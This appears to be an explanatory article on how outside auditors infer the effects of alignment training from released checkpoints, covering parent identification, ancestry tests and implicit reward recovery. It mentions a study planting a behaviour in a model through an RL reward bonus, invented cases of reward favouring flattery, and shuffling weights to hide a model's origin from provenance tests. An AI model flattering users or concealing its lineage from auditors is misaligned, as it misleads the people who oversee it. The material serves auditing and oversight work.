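# What outside auditors can infer about alignment training without intermediate checkpoints

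## The stages of alignment training and the checkpoints they leave

Alignment training turns a language model from a text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions, declines some requests and answers in a particular manner. It runs in stages, each of which changes the weights (the billions of numbers that make up the model) left by earlier training. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one point in training, and an intermediate checkpoint is any checkpoint between the start of training and the released model. Most developers publish either the last checkpoint, sometimes with one early one, or none at all. An outside auditor, meaning anyone who examines a model without having trained it, therefore often has to infer what alignment training did from the final model. How much they can infer depends on the question and on which checkpoints are missing.

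### From raw text to a chat model

Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because its developers released every stage. The paper *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole sequence.

In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a large body of text. Olmo 3 was pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers and code. Mid-training continues next-token prediction on a smaller, higher-quality set, in this case 100 billion tokens weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering. Olmo 3 was then trained briefly on long documents. The model produced by these stages is the base model.

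A base model may already have had some training toward being an assistant. Ettinger and colleagues included instruction data and "thinking traces" (reasoning written out before an answer) in mid-training to prepare the model for later stages. In the 7-billion-parameter version, the average mathematics score rose from 23.5 to 59.8 during mid-training. An auditor who uses the base model as the "before" picture will miss some of these earlier changes.

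Post-training is all the training that follows the base model. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example responses. The SFT data for Olmo 3 Think, the variant that reasons at length before answering, contained about 2.3 million examples, most generated by other reasoning models. Roughly 90,000 of the prompts concerned safety.

Preference optimization trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, making the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does this without a separate model to score the responses. The preferred response is not necessarily one that was compared with the other and judged better. For Olmo 3 Think, the team took the preferred response from a 32-billion-parameter model and the rejected one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model of the same family, expecting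 the larger model to reason better.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own responses, a scorer rates them, and each update makes high-scoring responses more likely. The scorer may be a reward model (a second network trained to predict human judgments), a language model acting as judge, or an automatic check such as running code against tests. Olmo 3's RL training used roughly 100,000 prompts, with automatic checks for mathematics, code and precise instructions, and a language model judge for general chat.

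Different stages can raise or lower the same score. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a judge model compares chat answers, the 32-billion-parameter Think model scored 69.1 after SFT, 78.6 after DPO, 74.2 after RL, and 69.1 after a longer RL run. Anyone comparing only the SFT and final checkpoints would see no change in this score. On the team's safety tests, the same four checkpoints scored 64.8, 65.3, 68.8, and 83.6, so most of the gain came during the extra RL.

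Few leading models follow a recipe this simple. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes how, by 2026, the big chat models go through many rounds of post-training, and several developers train specialist models separately and then distil them into one. In this kind of distillation, the final model writes responses and learns to match the specialists' probabilities for them. Kimi K3 had nine specialists, and DeepSeek V4 had more than ten. Such specialists shape the released model's behaviour but may not appear in its lineage, the sequence of checkpoints from which its weights descend. DeepSeek R1 has a similar side branch, an earlier RL checkpoint called R1-Zero that produced its first fine-tuning examples.

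### What a checkpoint holds, and why there are so many

A training checkpoint on a developer's disk contains more than the model's weights. *LLMTailor* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical setup. The optimizer, the algorithm that applies each update, keeps two running averages for every weight. Training also needs a full-precision master copy of the weights, because the working copy uses 16-bit numbers. Each of these three extra sets takes twice the space of the 16-bit model, so a complete checkpoint is at least seven times its size. Small configuration files record the current step and learning rate. A public download normally contains only the weights, which are enough to run the model or compare it with another, but not to resume training exactly where it stopped.

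Developers originally saved checkpoints so that a run could restart from the latest one after a machine failed, which is why they save them so often. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) reran the later training of the small model OLMo 2 1B and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 updates in mid-training and SFT, every 500 in DPO and every 200 in RL.

Developers also save checkpoints to choose among them. For the 32-billion-parameter model's SFT stage, Ettinger and colleagues trained at four learning rates in parallel and tested the results. They then merged two checkpoints trained at different rates, using a weighted average, to make the final SFT model. They made the 32-billion-parameter base model by averaging the last three checkpoints of the long-document run. So the model at the end of a stage may not match a checkpoint from any single training run.

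For most audits, the few checkpoints passed from one stage to the next matter much more than the hundreds saved within a stage.

### The reference model and the price of leaving it

A language model gives every possible response a probability, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. These products are very small, so people take their logarithms, which can be computed by adding the logarithms of the token probabilities. A response's log-probability is zero if the response is certain and more negative the less likely it is.

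During preference optimization and many forms of RL, the developer keeps a frozen copy of an earlier checkpoint, called the reference model, and penalizes the model being trained for drifting away from it. The reference model is usually the checkpoint from the start of the stage.

An invented example shows how the charge works. A user asks whether an essay is any good, and the model has only three possible answers: praise, criticism, or a change of subject. When RL begins it gives them 20%, 50% and 30% of the time. Afterwards the figures are 60%, 30% and 10%. The log-ratio of an answer is its log-probability under the trained model minus its log-probability under the reference, which here comes to +1.10 for praise, −0.51 for criticism and −1.10 for changing the subject. Now average these, weighting each by how often the trained model gives that answer:

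(0.6 × 1.10) − (0.3 × 0.51) − (0.1 × 1.10) ≈ 0.40

That average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the trained model from the reference. The KL penalty is this number multiplied by a coefficient, β, and it is subtracted from the reward. With β at 0.1, the penalty for the shift towards praise is 0.04 units of reward, so the shift is worthwhile only if it raises the average score by more than that. A larger β keeps the model closer to where it started. A real model has too many possible responses to list, so implementations sample responses and compute the difference token by token, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains.

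An auditor who has no copy of the model from the start of RL, and uses the base model instead, can misjudge what RL favoured. Suppose the base model gave praise 60% of the time, criticism 10%, and a change of subject 30%. SFT then cut praise to 20%, and RL raised it back to 60%. Measured from the base model, praise has a log-ratio of zero and criticism has one of +1.10. The auditor would wrongly conclude that RL rewarded criticism and had no effect on praise, and could not detect the mistake from the calculation.

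Some stages have no KL penalty, and using one is becoming less common. Olmo 3's RL stage dropped it. GLM-5 also dropped it, and the Kimi K2 and K3 recipes use no reference model, according to Lambert's *Lecture 10*. The checkpoint from the start of such a stage is still the stage's starting point, but the usual mathematical argument for reading a log-ratio as a reward no longer applies.

### Three auditors

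Audit access varies in depth. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines black-box access as sending inputs and analysing outputs, and white-box access as having the full weights, architecture and activations (the intermediate values a model computes while it runs). Grey-box access lies between the two, and *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) gives log-probabilities as one example.

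Auditors often have only an API, a service that takes prompts and returns responses. They can test behaviour on any prompt they think of, but no sample of prompts covers everything a user might type. They can compute log-probabilities only if the service returns them.

Another auditor has downloaded the final open weights. They can compute the probability the model assigns to any response, including ones it would almost never produce, read its activations, and fine-tune it further. But they have no other checkpoint to compare it with.

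A better-placed auditor has both the base model and the final weights, and can measure how much post-training changed the weights in total. This comparison doesn't separate the effects of the individual training stages.

Deeper access to a model matters more for some audit questions than others. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) varied how far into a model a simulated auditor could see, how many queries it could make, and how large its own detection model was. Extra queries and computing power helped most in estimating how differently a classifier treated two groups. Access was decisive for catching a developer who had passed off the response to one input as the response to another.

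But each of those levels of access gives a deeper view of the same finished model, while an intermediate checkpoint gives a view of an earlier one. Intermediate checkpoints don't fit neatly into the usual categories. *Frontier AI Auditing* has a separate class, outside-the-box access, for materials such as training data, code and logs, but a checkpoint is a set of weights, though not the deployed ones. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François et al., 2024) avoids this problem by listing intermediate checkpoints as a separate component from the base weights.

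### What each analysis needs

Four kinds of analysis depend on the training history. Implicit reward recovery infers the reward that would explain the observed log-ratios. Model diffing compares two models' outputs, activations or weights to find what changed. Stage attribution tries to identify which training stage is responsible for a behaviour, and training-data attribution tries to identify which training examples are.

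| Analysis | Checkpoints needed | Lost without them |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit reward recovery | Final model and true reference model | Separation of one stage's reward from other stages' effects |
| Model diffing | Models just before and just after the training in question | Any finer division of the change |
| Stage attribution | Models at every join; for some methods, the full training record | When the behaviour appeared |
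| Training-data attribution | Saves along the run, plus the training data | Each example's contribution to the result |

The evidence needed to attribute a behavior to a training stage depends on how strictly one defines "responsible". *Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2025) defines a stage's responsibility by how the final model would have behaved if that stage's updates had never happened. Its method estimates this without retraining, but requires a record of the weights and optimizer state throughout the run, which hardly any outsider has.

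*Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (Wei, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) argues that losing the checkpoints changes the question we can ask about how training data affected a model. A developer who can retrain the model without an example can measure what that example contributed, and one with checkpoints can trace its effect along the run. Someone with only the final model can measure just its sensitivity to the example, meaning how much the model would shift if training continued with or without it, and still needs the training data to do so.

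RL makes this harder because the model generates its own training examples, which are lost unless someone logs them. Even with checkpoints, the analysis may fail. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) planted a behaviour in a 1.5-billion-parameter model by adding a reward bonus, early in RL, for responses that contained a nonsense word. Standard attribution methods seemed to find the responses that taught the behaviour at more than four times the rate of chance. But ranking training steps by the size of their updates, with no information about the behaviour, did as well or better in two runs out of three. Within the early period, every method, including random guessing, scored within about 0.03 of its chance score. The methods had found the steps where the model was learning something, but could not identify which responses had taught it the word. This is one small model with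 an artificial behaviour, but comparing against update size takes little compute, and an RL attribution result that omits this check deserves suspicion.

### Three questions that look alike

Auditors can easily confuse three separate questions: how a model behaves, what training changed, and which training caused the change. For example, "the model flatters users" describes behaviour, "post-training made it flatter users" describes a change, and "the reward model made it flatter users" names a cause.

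A study of Olmo 3 at the 7-billion-parameter scale illustrates the gaps between them. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) sampled 16 responses to the same prompt from each checkpoint and measured how much they differed in meaning. The final Think model and the final Instruct model (a variant that answers directly) both give rather uniform responses, which anyone can establish by sampling from them. Comparing them with the base model shows how much variety post-training removed. Think keeps 38% of the base model's variety and Instruct keeps 34%, so the two appear to have lost variety in the same way.

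The intermediate checkpoints show that Think and Instruct lost variety in different ways. Think lost 62% of the base model's variety at SFT, lost 4% more at DPO, and regained 4% in RL. Instruct was 38% below the base model after SFT, then lost another 23% at DPO and 5% in RL. Instruct's SFT stage started from Think's SFT checkpoint, which was already 62% down, so that stage restored some of the lost variety.

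Even with every checkpoint, the cause of the loss of variety is uncertain. Both variants went through the same RL method, which raised variety slightly in one and lowered it in the other, so RL does not consistently reduce or increase variety. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the composition of the training data determines the loss, because the stage where it occurs varies with the data. But the two variants also began SFT from different checkpoints, so the data may not explain the difference. To identify the cause, someone has to rerun the training with one thing changed, or assume what such a rerun would show. An auditor who only wants to know what changed still needs the earlier model or an assumption about what it was like. With the final model alone and no further assumptions, an auditor can determine only how that model behaves.

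## Finding out which checkpoints exist and which one is the parent

To measure what a training stage did, an auditor needs the checkpoint that the stage started from, called its parent. So the auditor first has to work out which checkpoints the developer made, which are public, and which one each stage started from. An auditor can often guess the parent from a model's name, but the guess is sometimes wrong.

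### What developers release

Olmo 3 is one of the more open releases, with every stage public. Ettinger and colleagues also released its data, code and training logs, and they name Marin and Apertus as other projects that publish material from the whole training sequence. Olmo 3's pretraining checkpoints are in the same repository as the base model, under their own revision names. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) used seven of them at each model size, from step 0 to the end of the first pretraining stage. The same step number can correspond to different amounts of training data at different sizes. The 32-billion-parameter model had seen about 8.4 billion tokens by step 1,000, while the 7-billion-parameter model took 2,000 steps to see as many.

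The checkpoint from the end of the first pretraining stage is a cleaner baseline than the base model for auditors studying where assistant-like behaviour began, because it predates the instruction data in mid-training.

Some developers publish one checkpoint per post-training stage instead of the whole run. *COOPSHIFT* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a study of how models cooperate in repeated games, uses seven lineages that each have a public base model, a public SFT model and a public model from a later preference or RL stage. Auditors can use its list of lineages as a partial catalogue of the checkpoints available to them.

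| Lineage | Base model | Later checkpoints in the study | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | Olmo 3 7B | Instruct-SFT, Instruct-DPO | Another SFT stage comes before Instruct-SFT |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | SmolLM2 1.7B | SFT, DPO | The SFT release names an 8k-context parent |
| Zephyr 7B | Mistral 7B v0.1 | SFT, DPO | Base model from another developer |
| Tülu 3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | SFT, DPO | Base model from another developer |
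| InternLM2 7B | InternLM2-Base 7B | SFT, RL | A second public base model is not the parent |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | DeepSeekMath 7B Base | SFT, RL | The SFT model has the name "Instruct" |
| Nemotron-Cascade 8B | Qwen3 8B Base | SFT, RL | Base model from another developer; later stages are subfolders of one repository |

Three of the seven lineages cross from one organisation to another. The Allen Institute can document everything it did to make Tülu 3, but not what Meta did to make Llama 3.1, the model it started from.

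Other developers, such as Google with Gemma 3, release only a base model and a final one. Releases can also vary within a model family. Alibaba published a base model for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3, and Nvidia used it for Nemotron-Cascade, but Ettinger and colleagues note that the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 has no released base. Someone auditing the larger model has only the final weights. For models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, outsiders have only an API.

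Even when a base model is public, the checkpoints between it and the final model often aren't. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared base and post-trained models from six open-weight families, but had stage-by-stage checkpoints for only two. Six families chosen for another purpose can't reliably show how often intermediate checkpoints are available, but an auditor shouldn't expect to find them.

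### How a plausible guess goes wrong

The obvious members of Olmo 3's Instruct line are the base model, Instruct-SFT, Instruct-DPO and the final Instruct model. Instruct-SFT starts from Think-SFT, the first checkpoint of the reasoning line, although anyone would guess from this list that each model is the parent of the next.

Ettinger and colleagues put the thinking stage before Instruct training because it improved the result. They trained an intermediate 7-billion-parameter Instruct model both ways, and its average over ten benchmarks was 47.8 with the thinking stage and 44.5 without it. The mathematics score rose by 5.6 points, while the chat score on AlpacaEval barely changed. *Olmo 3* documents the choice, but in a short paragraph deep in a very long paper.

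An auditor who compares Instruct-SFT with the base model is therefore measuring two training runs, Think's SFT and then training on about 2.2 million direct-answer examples. Treating the base model as the parent can reverse a finding. Instruct-SFT restored some of the variety that Think-SFT had removed, but a comparison with the base model shows only a loss. Liu and colleagues' Olmo lineage goes straight from the base model to Instruct-SFT, so their "SFT" step covers both runs. This is fair for measuring the overall effect of supervised fine-tuning, but it can't isolate the effect of the Instruct data.

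*Olmo Hybrid* (2026) describes a model with a different architecture that, like Olmo 3, went through thinking SFT, then instruction tuning, then DPO. Some RL models have no SFT parent. Karouzos and colleagues mapped 13 Olmo 3 checkpoints at the 7-billion-parameter scale, and six of them came from RL applied directly to the base model.

InternLM2, a family of models from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and its partners, can mislead auditors in a different way. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *InternLM2 Technical Report*, released chat models from before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) so that outsiders could study its effect. But at 7 and 20 billion parameters, two public models could each be taken for the base: InternLM2-Base and InternLM2, which had additional pretraining.

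InternLM2-Chat descends from InternLM2-Base, not plain InternLM2, even though its name suggests the latter. InternLM gives InternLM2-Base as the starting point in the model card (the description published with a model's weights) for the 20-billion-parameter SFT model, and Liu and colleagues found the same for the 7-billion-parameter version.

The benchmark table on that same card makes the wrong guess easier to make, because it lists plain InternLM2-20B beside InternLM2-Chat-20B and has no column for the chat model's actual starting point. The two models are on separate branches from InternLM2-Base, so the 6.4-point difference between their scores on the MATH benchmark (25.5 and 31.9) doesn't measure what post-training added.

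An auditor can't assume the same answer applies to the smallest model either. InternLM describes the 1.8-billion-parameter SFT model as a fine-tune of plain InternLM2-1.8B, so the auditor has to check the parent separately for each size.

Sometimes the developer names a parent that doesn't clearly match any public model. For example, the SFT release of SmolLM2, a small model from Hugging Face, lists a parent with an 8k context (about 8,000 tokens). Liu and colleagues used the published 1.7-billion-parameter base model instead and noted the difference in their appendix. An auditor who does the same should state that the published model is a substitute, even though it may be a good one.

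Merging complicates the question further because a merged model has more than one parent. Ettinger and colleagues, for example, mid-trained the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 in two parallel runs of 100 billion tokens each and then merged the two resulting models.

The parent is hardest to identify when the developer says almost nothing. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) needed the reference model behind each DPO-trained model they tested in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*. For some, including Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct and the Qwen chat models of the time, the documentation said only "trained with DPO", which didn't make clear whether the reference model was a base model or an SFT model. When they tried a similar but wrong base model as the reference, accuracy fell to about the level of random guessing.

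### Documentation, tokenizer and architecture

Documentation is the easiest place to start and the only source that can name a parent outright. When the parent is documented, it is usually in a single sentence in a model card, technical report or training configuration file. An auditor should look for the intermediate model's card as well as the final model's, because developers often describe only the most recent training step. InternLM's SFT card, for example, gives the parents of both the SFT model and the chat model. Benchmark tables and model names are weaker evidence.

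The next check is whether the suspected parent and child have the same tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and the same architecture, meaning the number and size of their layers. This takes minutes and needs only the small files that accompany the weights. A mismatch is a reason to doubt the suspected relationship, but neither a match nor a mismatch is conclusive.

A mismatch doesn't rule out a parent. Ettinger and colleagues added special tokens for tool use to the Instruct model's vocabulary but encoded the same markers as ordinary text for the Think model. An auditor who required identical vocabularies would reject the true parent. The architecture can also change, as when Meta made the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 partly by pruning the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, which means removing parts of its network.

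A matching architecture doesn't prove descent either. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) collected 21 public models with the Llama 7B architecture. The models fell into six family trees, each starting from different random weights.

### Distance between weights

An auditor who has the weights of both models can subtract one set from the other and measure the size of the difference. Fine-tuning usually changes weights only a little, so a parent should be close to its child. If there are several candidate parents, the closest is the natural first guess.

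An invented example shows when this works. Suppose one stage moves a model 5 units from the base, and the next moves it 3 units more in an unrelated direction. In a space with billions of dimensions, unrelated directions are almost always close to perpendicular, so Pythagoras' theorem gives the distance from the final model back to the base:

√(5² + 3²) ≈ 5.8

The distance to the true parent is 3, so the nearest candidate is the right one. But if the second stage had undone 3 of the first stage's 5 units, the final model would be 3 units from its parent and only 2 from the base, and the auditor would wrongly choose the base.

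It is also hard to tell a parent from a close sibling. If a short DPO run on the same parent produced a sibling only 0.1 units away from it, again in an unrelated direction, the model under audit would be 3 units from its parent and about 3.002 from the sibling. An auditor can measure that difference exactly, but a slight overlap between the two training runs would be enough to make the sibling closer than the parent.

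Raw distance is also unreliable for deciding whether two models are related. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work in which some related pairs were further apart than unrelated ones, so they compared each distance with a baseline. A layer's hidden units, which compute its intermediate values, can be reordered without changing what the model does, provided that the connected weights move with them. They made 99 randomly reordered copies of one model and measured the distance from each copy to the other model. If the models are unrelated, the original order should be no closer than a random one. For related pairs it was closer than all 99, which gives a p-value of 0.01, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the models are unrelated. More copies could give a smaller p-value, but each one requires another full comparison.

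### Tests for shared ancestry

Zhu and colleagues' stronger tests also rely on the order of hidden units, but don't require making all those copies. The random starting weights set this order, and fine-tuning preserves it. Unit 17 in a fine-tuned model therefore still resembles unit 17 in its parent, while the 17th units of two unrelated models don't resemble each other.

The test takes one layer from each model and pairs up their units, one to one, so that the paired units are as similar as possible. It then checks how well the pairing preserves the original order, using Spearman's rank correlation:

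ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (h(h² − 1))

Here h is the number of units and d is the difference in position within each pair. If there are four units, and the first two pair with their own counterparts while the last two are swapped, Σd² is 2 and ρ is 0.8. A real layer has thousands of units, so even a modest correlation would be extremely unlikely by chance. The test converts each layer's correlation to a p-value and combines the p-values using Fisher's method, which adds their logarithms.

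The 21 models make 210 pairs, and the tests identified all 69 that are related. For the related pairs that Zhu and colleagues list with Llama 2 7B, the p-values were too small for a 64-bit number to represent. One of those relatives was Llemma, a mathematics model trained on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number used to pretrain Llama 2. Ordinary post-training involves far less training than that, so it is unlikely to hide a model's ancestry.

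The auditor chooses the false alarm rate. With a p-value threshold of 0.05, about one unrelated pair in twenty will look related. Zhu and colleagues also tested a hard case: two 7-billion-parameter models with the same architecture and training data but different random starting weights and data order. They compared the models at four points in training with four tests, and one of the 16 p-values was below 0.05, about as many as chance would produce. Related models have much lower p-values, so an auditor can set a far stricter threshold and still detect almost all of them.

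The test can also correct assumptions based on a model's name. It linked Miqu-70B, a leaked Mistral model, to Llama 2 70B. It found no link between Llama 2 70B and Llama 3.1 70B (p = 0.57), although both are Meta models of the same size.

Someone could hide a model's origin from these tests by shuffling its hidden units after fine-tuning, so Zhu and colleagues built a version that withstands shuffling. It pairs up the two models' units twice, using two different sets of values from the same layer, and checks whether the pairings agree. The 141 unrelated model pairs had evenly spread scores, as they should, and every related pair scored close to zero. The test still worked after the researchers replaced individual layers of a fine-tuned model with newly trained ones. It also works across architectures and could trace which layers of the smaller Llama 3.2 models came from which layers of Llama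 3.1. Unlike the simpler tests, it has no mathematical guarantee of its false-alarm rate.

For an alignment audit, the main weakness of all these tests is that they detect whether two models share an ancestor but don't identify which is the parent. Olmo 3's base model, Think-SFT and Instruct-SFT all belong to one tree, so the result should be equally positive for the right parent and the wrong one. The same is true of InternLM2 and InternLM2-Base. The tests can rule out a candidate from a different family, but to choose among related candidates the auditor has to go back to documentation and distances.

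The tests also miss influence that doesn't pass through the weights. Zhu and colleagues count two models as independent if they began from different random weights, even if one learned from the other's outputs. The tests would therefore not detect a specialist model that a developer distilled into the final one.

### When only outputs are available

An auditor with API access can only compare what the models write. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) sends the same prompts to a suspected parent and child and counts how often both produce the same next token. The tester avoids prompts with an obvious continuation, since any two models would agree on those. The agreement rate means little by itself, so the method also measures how often the suspected parent agrees with control models, which do a similar job but come from independent developers. If the suspected child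 agrees with the suspected parent significantly more often than the controls do, the test reports a relationship.

The controls are essential. Zhu and colleagues found that directly comparing next-token probabilities didn't separate related from unrelated models. Code Llama, a fine-tune of Llama 2, differed more from Llama 2 than the original Llama and Amber did, even though those two models were trained independently of Llama 2.

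Good controls may be hard to find. Olmo Hybrid's Instruct SFT and DPO data are identical to Olmo 3's, though the architectures differ. Two such models could agree unusually often because they were trained on the same examples. If none of the controls were trained on those examples, the auditor could wrongly attribute the agreement to shared weights.

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) instead looks for traces of the order in which a model saw its training documents. Two developers who use the same documents would hardly ever shuffle them the same way, so this avoids the problem of shared data. The developer of the suspected parent has to disclose at least part of the order, such as the relative order of the Wikipedia articles. The test may also require a large amount of text from the suspected child or retraining several models.

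Both methods suit a developer who suspects that someone has built a product on their model. They help much less with an API-only model whose ancestors are all private, because the auditor has no candidate parent to test. In that case the auditor has to rely on what the developer chooses to disclose about the model's lineage.

### What to record when the parent is uncertain

An audit report should identify the exact files it used. For Olmo 3, that means the repository and the revision, since one repository contains many checkpoints. It should also give the evidence for each parent and distinguish a developer's explicit statement from an inference based on names, distances or tests. If the auditor used a substitute, as Liu and colleagues did for SmolLM2, the reader needs to know which model it replaced.

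When several checkpoints could be the parent, the safest course is to run the analysis with each of them and publish all the results. A finding that holds for every candidate doesn't depend on knowing which one is the parent. The direction of the change in variety at Olmo 3's Instruct-SFT stage does depend on the candidate used, so an auditor who didn't know the parent could report only that the direction was undetermined.

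The list of candidate parents should include checkpoints that nobody outside the developer has seen. Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct was "trained with DPO", but that training could have started from the public base model or from an SFT model that Mistral never released. An auditor can test the public model, but a result that supports it as the parent doesn't rule out the unreleased one.

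## Recovering the reward a model was trained on

An auditor who has the checkpoints from the start and end of a training stage can use the log-ratios between them to see which responses became more likely. If the developer used a KL penalty, the auditor can also infer the reward from those changes and check whether it favoured what the developer says it did.

### Working back from the penalty

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the calculation on which DPO rests. Take a single prompt, x. The reference model gives a response y the probability π_ref(y|x), the model in training gives it π(y|x), and its reward is r(x,y). Training looks for the π with the highest average reward after subtracting β times the KL divergence. Both parts are averages over the responses that π produces, so they combine into one:

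average of [ r(x,y) − β·log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ]

Now build a new set of probabilities by multiplying each of the reference model's probabilities by exp(r/β), which raises high-scoring responses relative to low-scoring ones:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x,y)/β ) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β) over every possible response. Dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. Rewriting the objective in terms of π* gives

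β·log Z(x) − β·KL( π ‖ π* )

The first term is the same whatever π is. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best possible π is π* itself. Taking logarithms of the formula for π* and rearranging gives the reward:

r(x,y) = β·log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β·log Z(x)

The first term, β times the log-ratio, is the implicit reward. The second is the same for every response to a given prompt.

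In the earlier essay example, praise, criticism and changing the subject had log-ratios of 1.10, −0.51 and −1.10. With β at 0.1, the implicit rewards are 0.11, −0.05 and −0.11. The actual scores might have been 0.61, 0.45 and 0.39, or any other three numbers with the same gaps between them. The auditor can't calculate Z(x) to find out which, because the sum includes the unknown rewards.

For many questions the auditor doesn't need to know Z(x), because it cancels when comparing two responses to the same prompt. The reward for praise was higher than the reward for criticism by 0.1 × (1.10 + 0.51), or about 0.16, whatever Z(x) was. Z(x) doesn't cancel across prompts, so the auditor can't tell whether praising this essay scored higher than refusing another user's request.

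Developers don't always publish β either. An auditor who assumes 0.2 when the true value was 0.1 will double every gap, but any positive value gives the same ranking, so praise still comes first. Claims about the strength of a preference, however, depend on β. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for turning scores into choices, the probability of preferring one response to another is 1/(1 + exp(−gap)). A gap of 0.16 means a judge would choose praise over criticism 54% of the time, and a gap of 0.32 means 58%.

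Only the total for a whole response has a clear interpretation, so the same calculation on single words doesn't show which ones earned the reward. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) derives the token-level version, in which β times a token's log-ratio equals the reward for that token plus the change in the value of what can follow it. A high log-ratio on the word "Great" could therefore mean that the scorer rewarded the word itself, or that answers beginning with it tend to earn more reward later.

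### When the formula holds

The derivation assumes that training reached the optimum. RL rarely gets there, because it learns only from the responses the model writes during training. Suppose a response has a one-in-a-million chance under the reference model. If the developer samples 10,000 responses to that prompt, there is about a 1% chance that it appears at all. If it never appears, its log-ratio will stay near zero unless training on other responses shifts it. The auditor will then conclude that its reward was neutral, even if the reward model would have given it the top score. Recovered rewards are therefore least reliable for rare responses, which include many of those that matter most in a safety audit.

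The reward is easier to recover from a model trained with DPO. DPO defines the reward as β times the log-ratio and adjusts the model until that reward predicts the preference data, so the formula gives the model's implicit reward at any point in training. How closely this reward matches the preferences of the people or models that labelled the data depends on how well the training fitted those preferences.

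The derivation fails without a KL penalty. A model that maximized average reward alone would give all its probability to the top-scoring response, whether it scored 0.16 or 0.0001 higher than the next best, so an auditor couldn't infer the size of the gap from the model's probabilities. Real training stops well before that point, so the log-ratios depend on the learning rate and the number of updates as well as on the reward.

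This rules out the RL stages of Olmo 3, GLM-5 and the recent Kimi models. Log-ratios still show which responses became more likely in these runs, but an auditor shouldn't present them as the reward. If a lineage has a DPO stage, the auditor can apply the formula there, because DPO always uses a reference model.

The formula still holds without an overall penalty in one special case, when each update maximizes the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the model produced by the previous update. Applying the formula T times then gives the same expression, with β replaced by the penalty coefficient divided by T. Practical RL algorithms limit each update more crudely, so the ranking may well still hold for them, but it isn't mathematically guaranteed.

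Finally, the auditor needs the true reference model. Using a substitute adds an error of β times the log-ratio between the true reference and the substitute, which can be large enough to reverse the ranking. The true reference may also be a checkpoint the auditor wouldn't think to look for. For example, when the SFT model behind a preference dataset wasn't available, Rafailov and colleagues made a reference by fine-tuning a model on the preferred responses alone.

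### Different rewards, same model

Even if every condition holds, more than one reward fits the evidence, a problem researchers call non-identifiability. Rafailov and colleagues show that adding any amount to the reward that depends only on the prompt leaves the optimal model unchanged. A reward model that took five points off every answer to a medical question would, in theory, produce the same model as one that didn't. An auditor could not detect the deduction from the model, but it would not have affected the model's behaviour either.

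Not knowing the reference model leaves a more serious ambiguity. Here are two invented training runs, both with β at 0.1, that end with exactly the same model:

| Answer | Run A: start | Run A: reward | Run B: start | Run B: reward | Final model, both runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praise | 20% | 0.61 | 80% | 0.47 | 60% |
| Criticism | 50% | 0.45 | 15% | 0.57 | 30% |
| Change of subject | 30% | 0.39 | 5% | 0.57 | 10% |

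The reward favoured flattery in run A and discouraged it in run B. Both final models produce 60% praise, so an auditor who has only the final model can't tell which run produced it, however many responses they sample. An auditor who also has the starting checkpoint can tell immediately.

A reward can also be divided among tokens in different ways without changing the optimal model. Suppose "Great essay" earns nothing for the first word and one point for the second, while "Great mistake" earns nothing for either word. Now add one point for "Great" and subtract one from whatever word follows it. "Great essay" still totals one and "Great mistake" still totals zero. Rafailov and colleagues therefore count two token-level rewards as equivalent if they differ only by this kind of shift.

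Limited data creates another ambiguity, which the auditor can reduce. If every flattering answer in the sample is also long, a reward for flattery and a reward for length explain the sample equally well. The auditor can separate them by collecting short flattering answers and long critical ones. More samples don't help with a reward shift that applies equally to every answer to a prompt, or with an unknown starting model.

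### Fitting a reward to samples

The log-ratio formula requires the probability of the same response under both models, which an ordinary API doesn't provide. Inverse reinforcement learning (inverse RL) works from the responses themselves, looking for a reward under which they score well. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes text generation as a decision problem in which only the reward is missing. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and adding that token gives the next state.

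In the audit version, researchers collect, for each of thousands of prompts, one response from the RL-trained model and at least one from a baseline, normally the model before RL. They train a scoring function to rate the RL-trained model's response higher. This needs no log-probabilities from either model, but it does need a baseline, because the reward is fitted to the differences between the two sets of responses.

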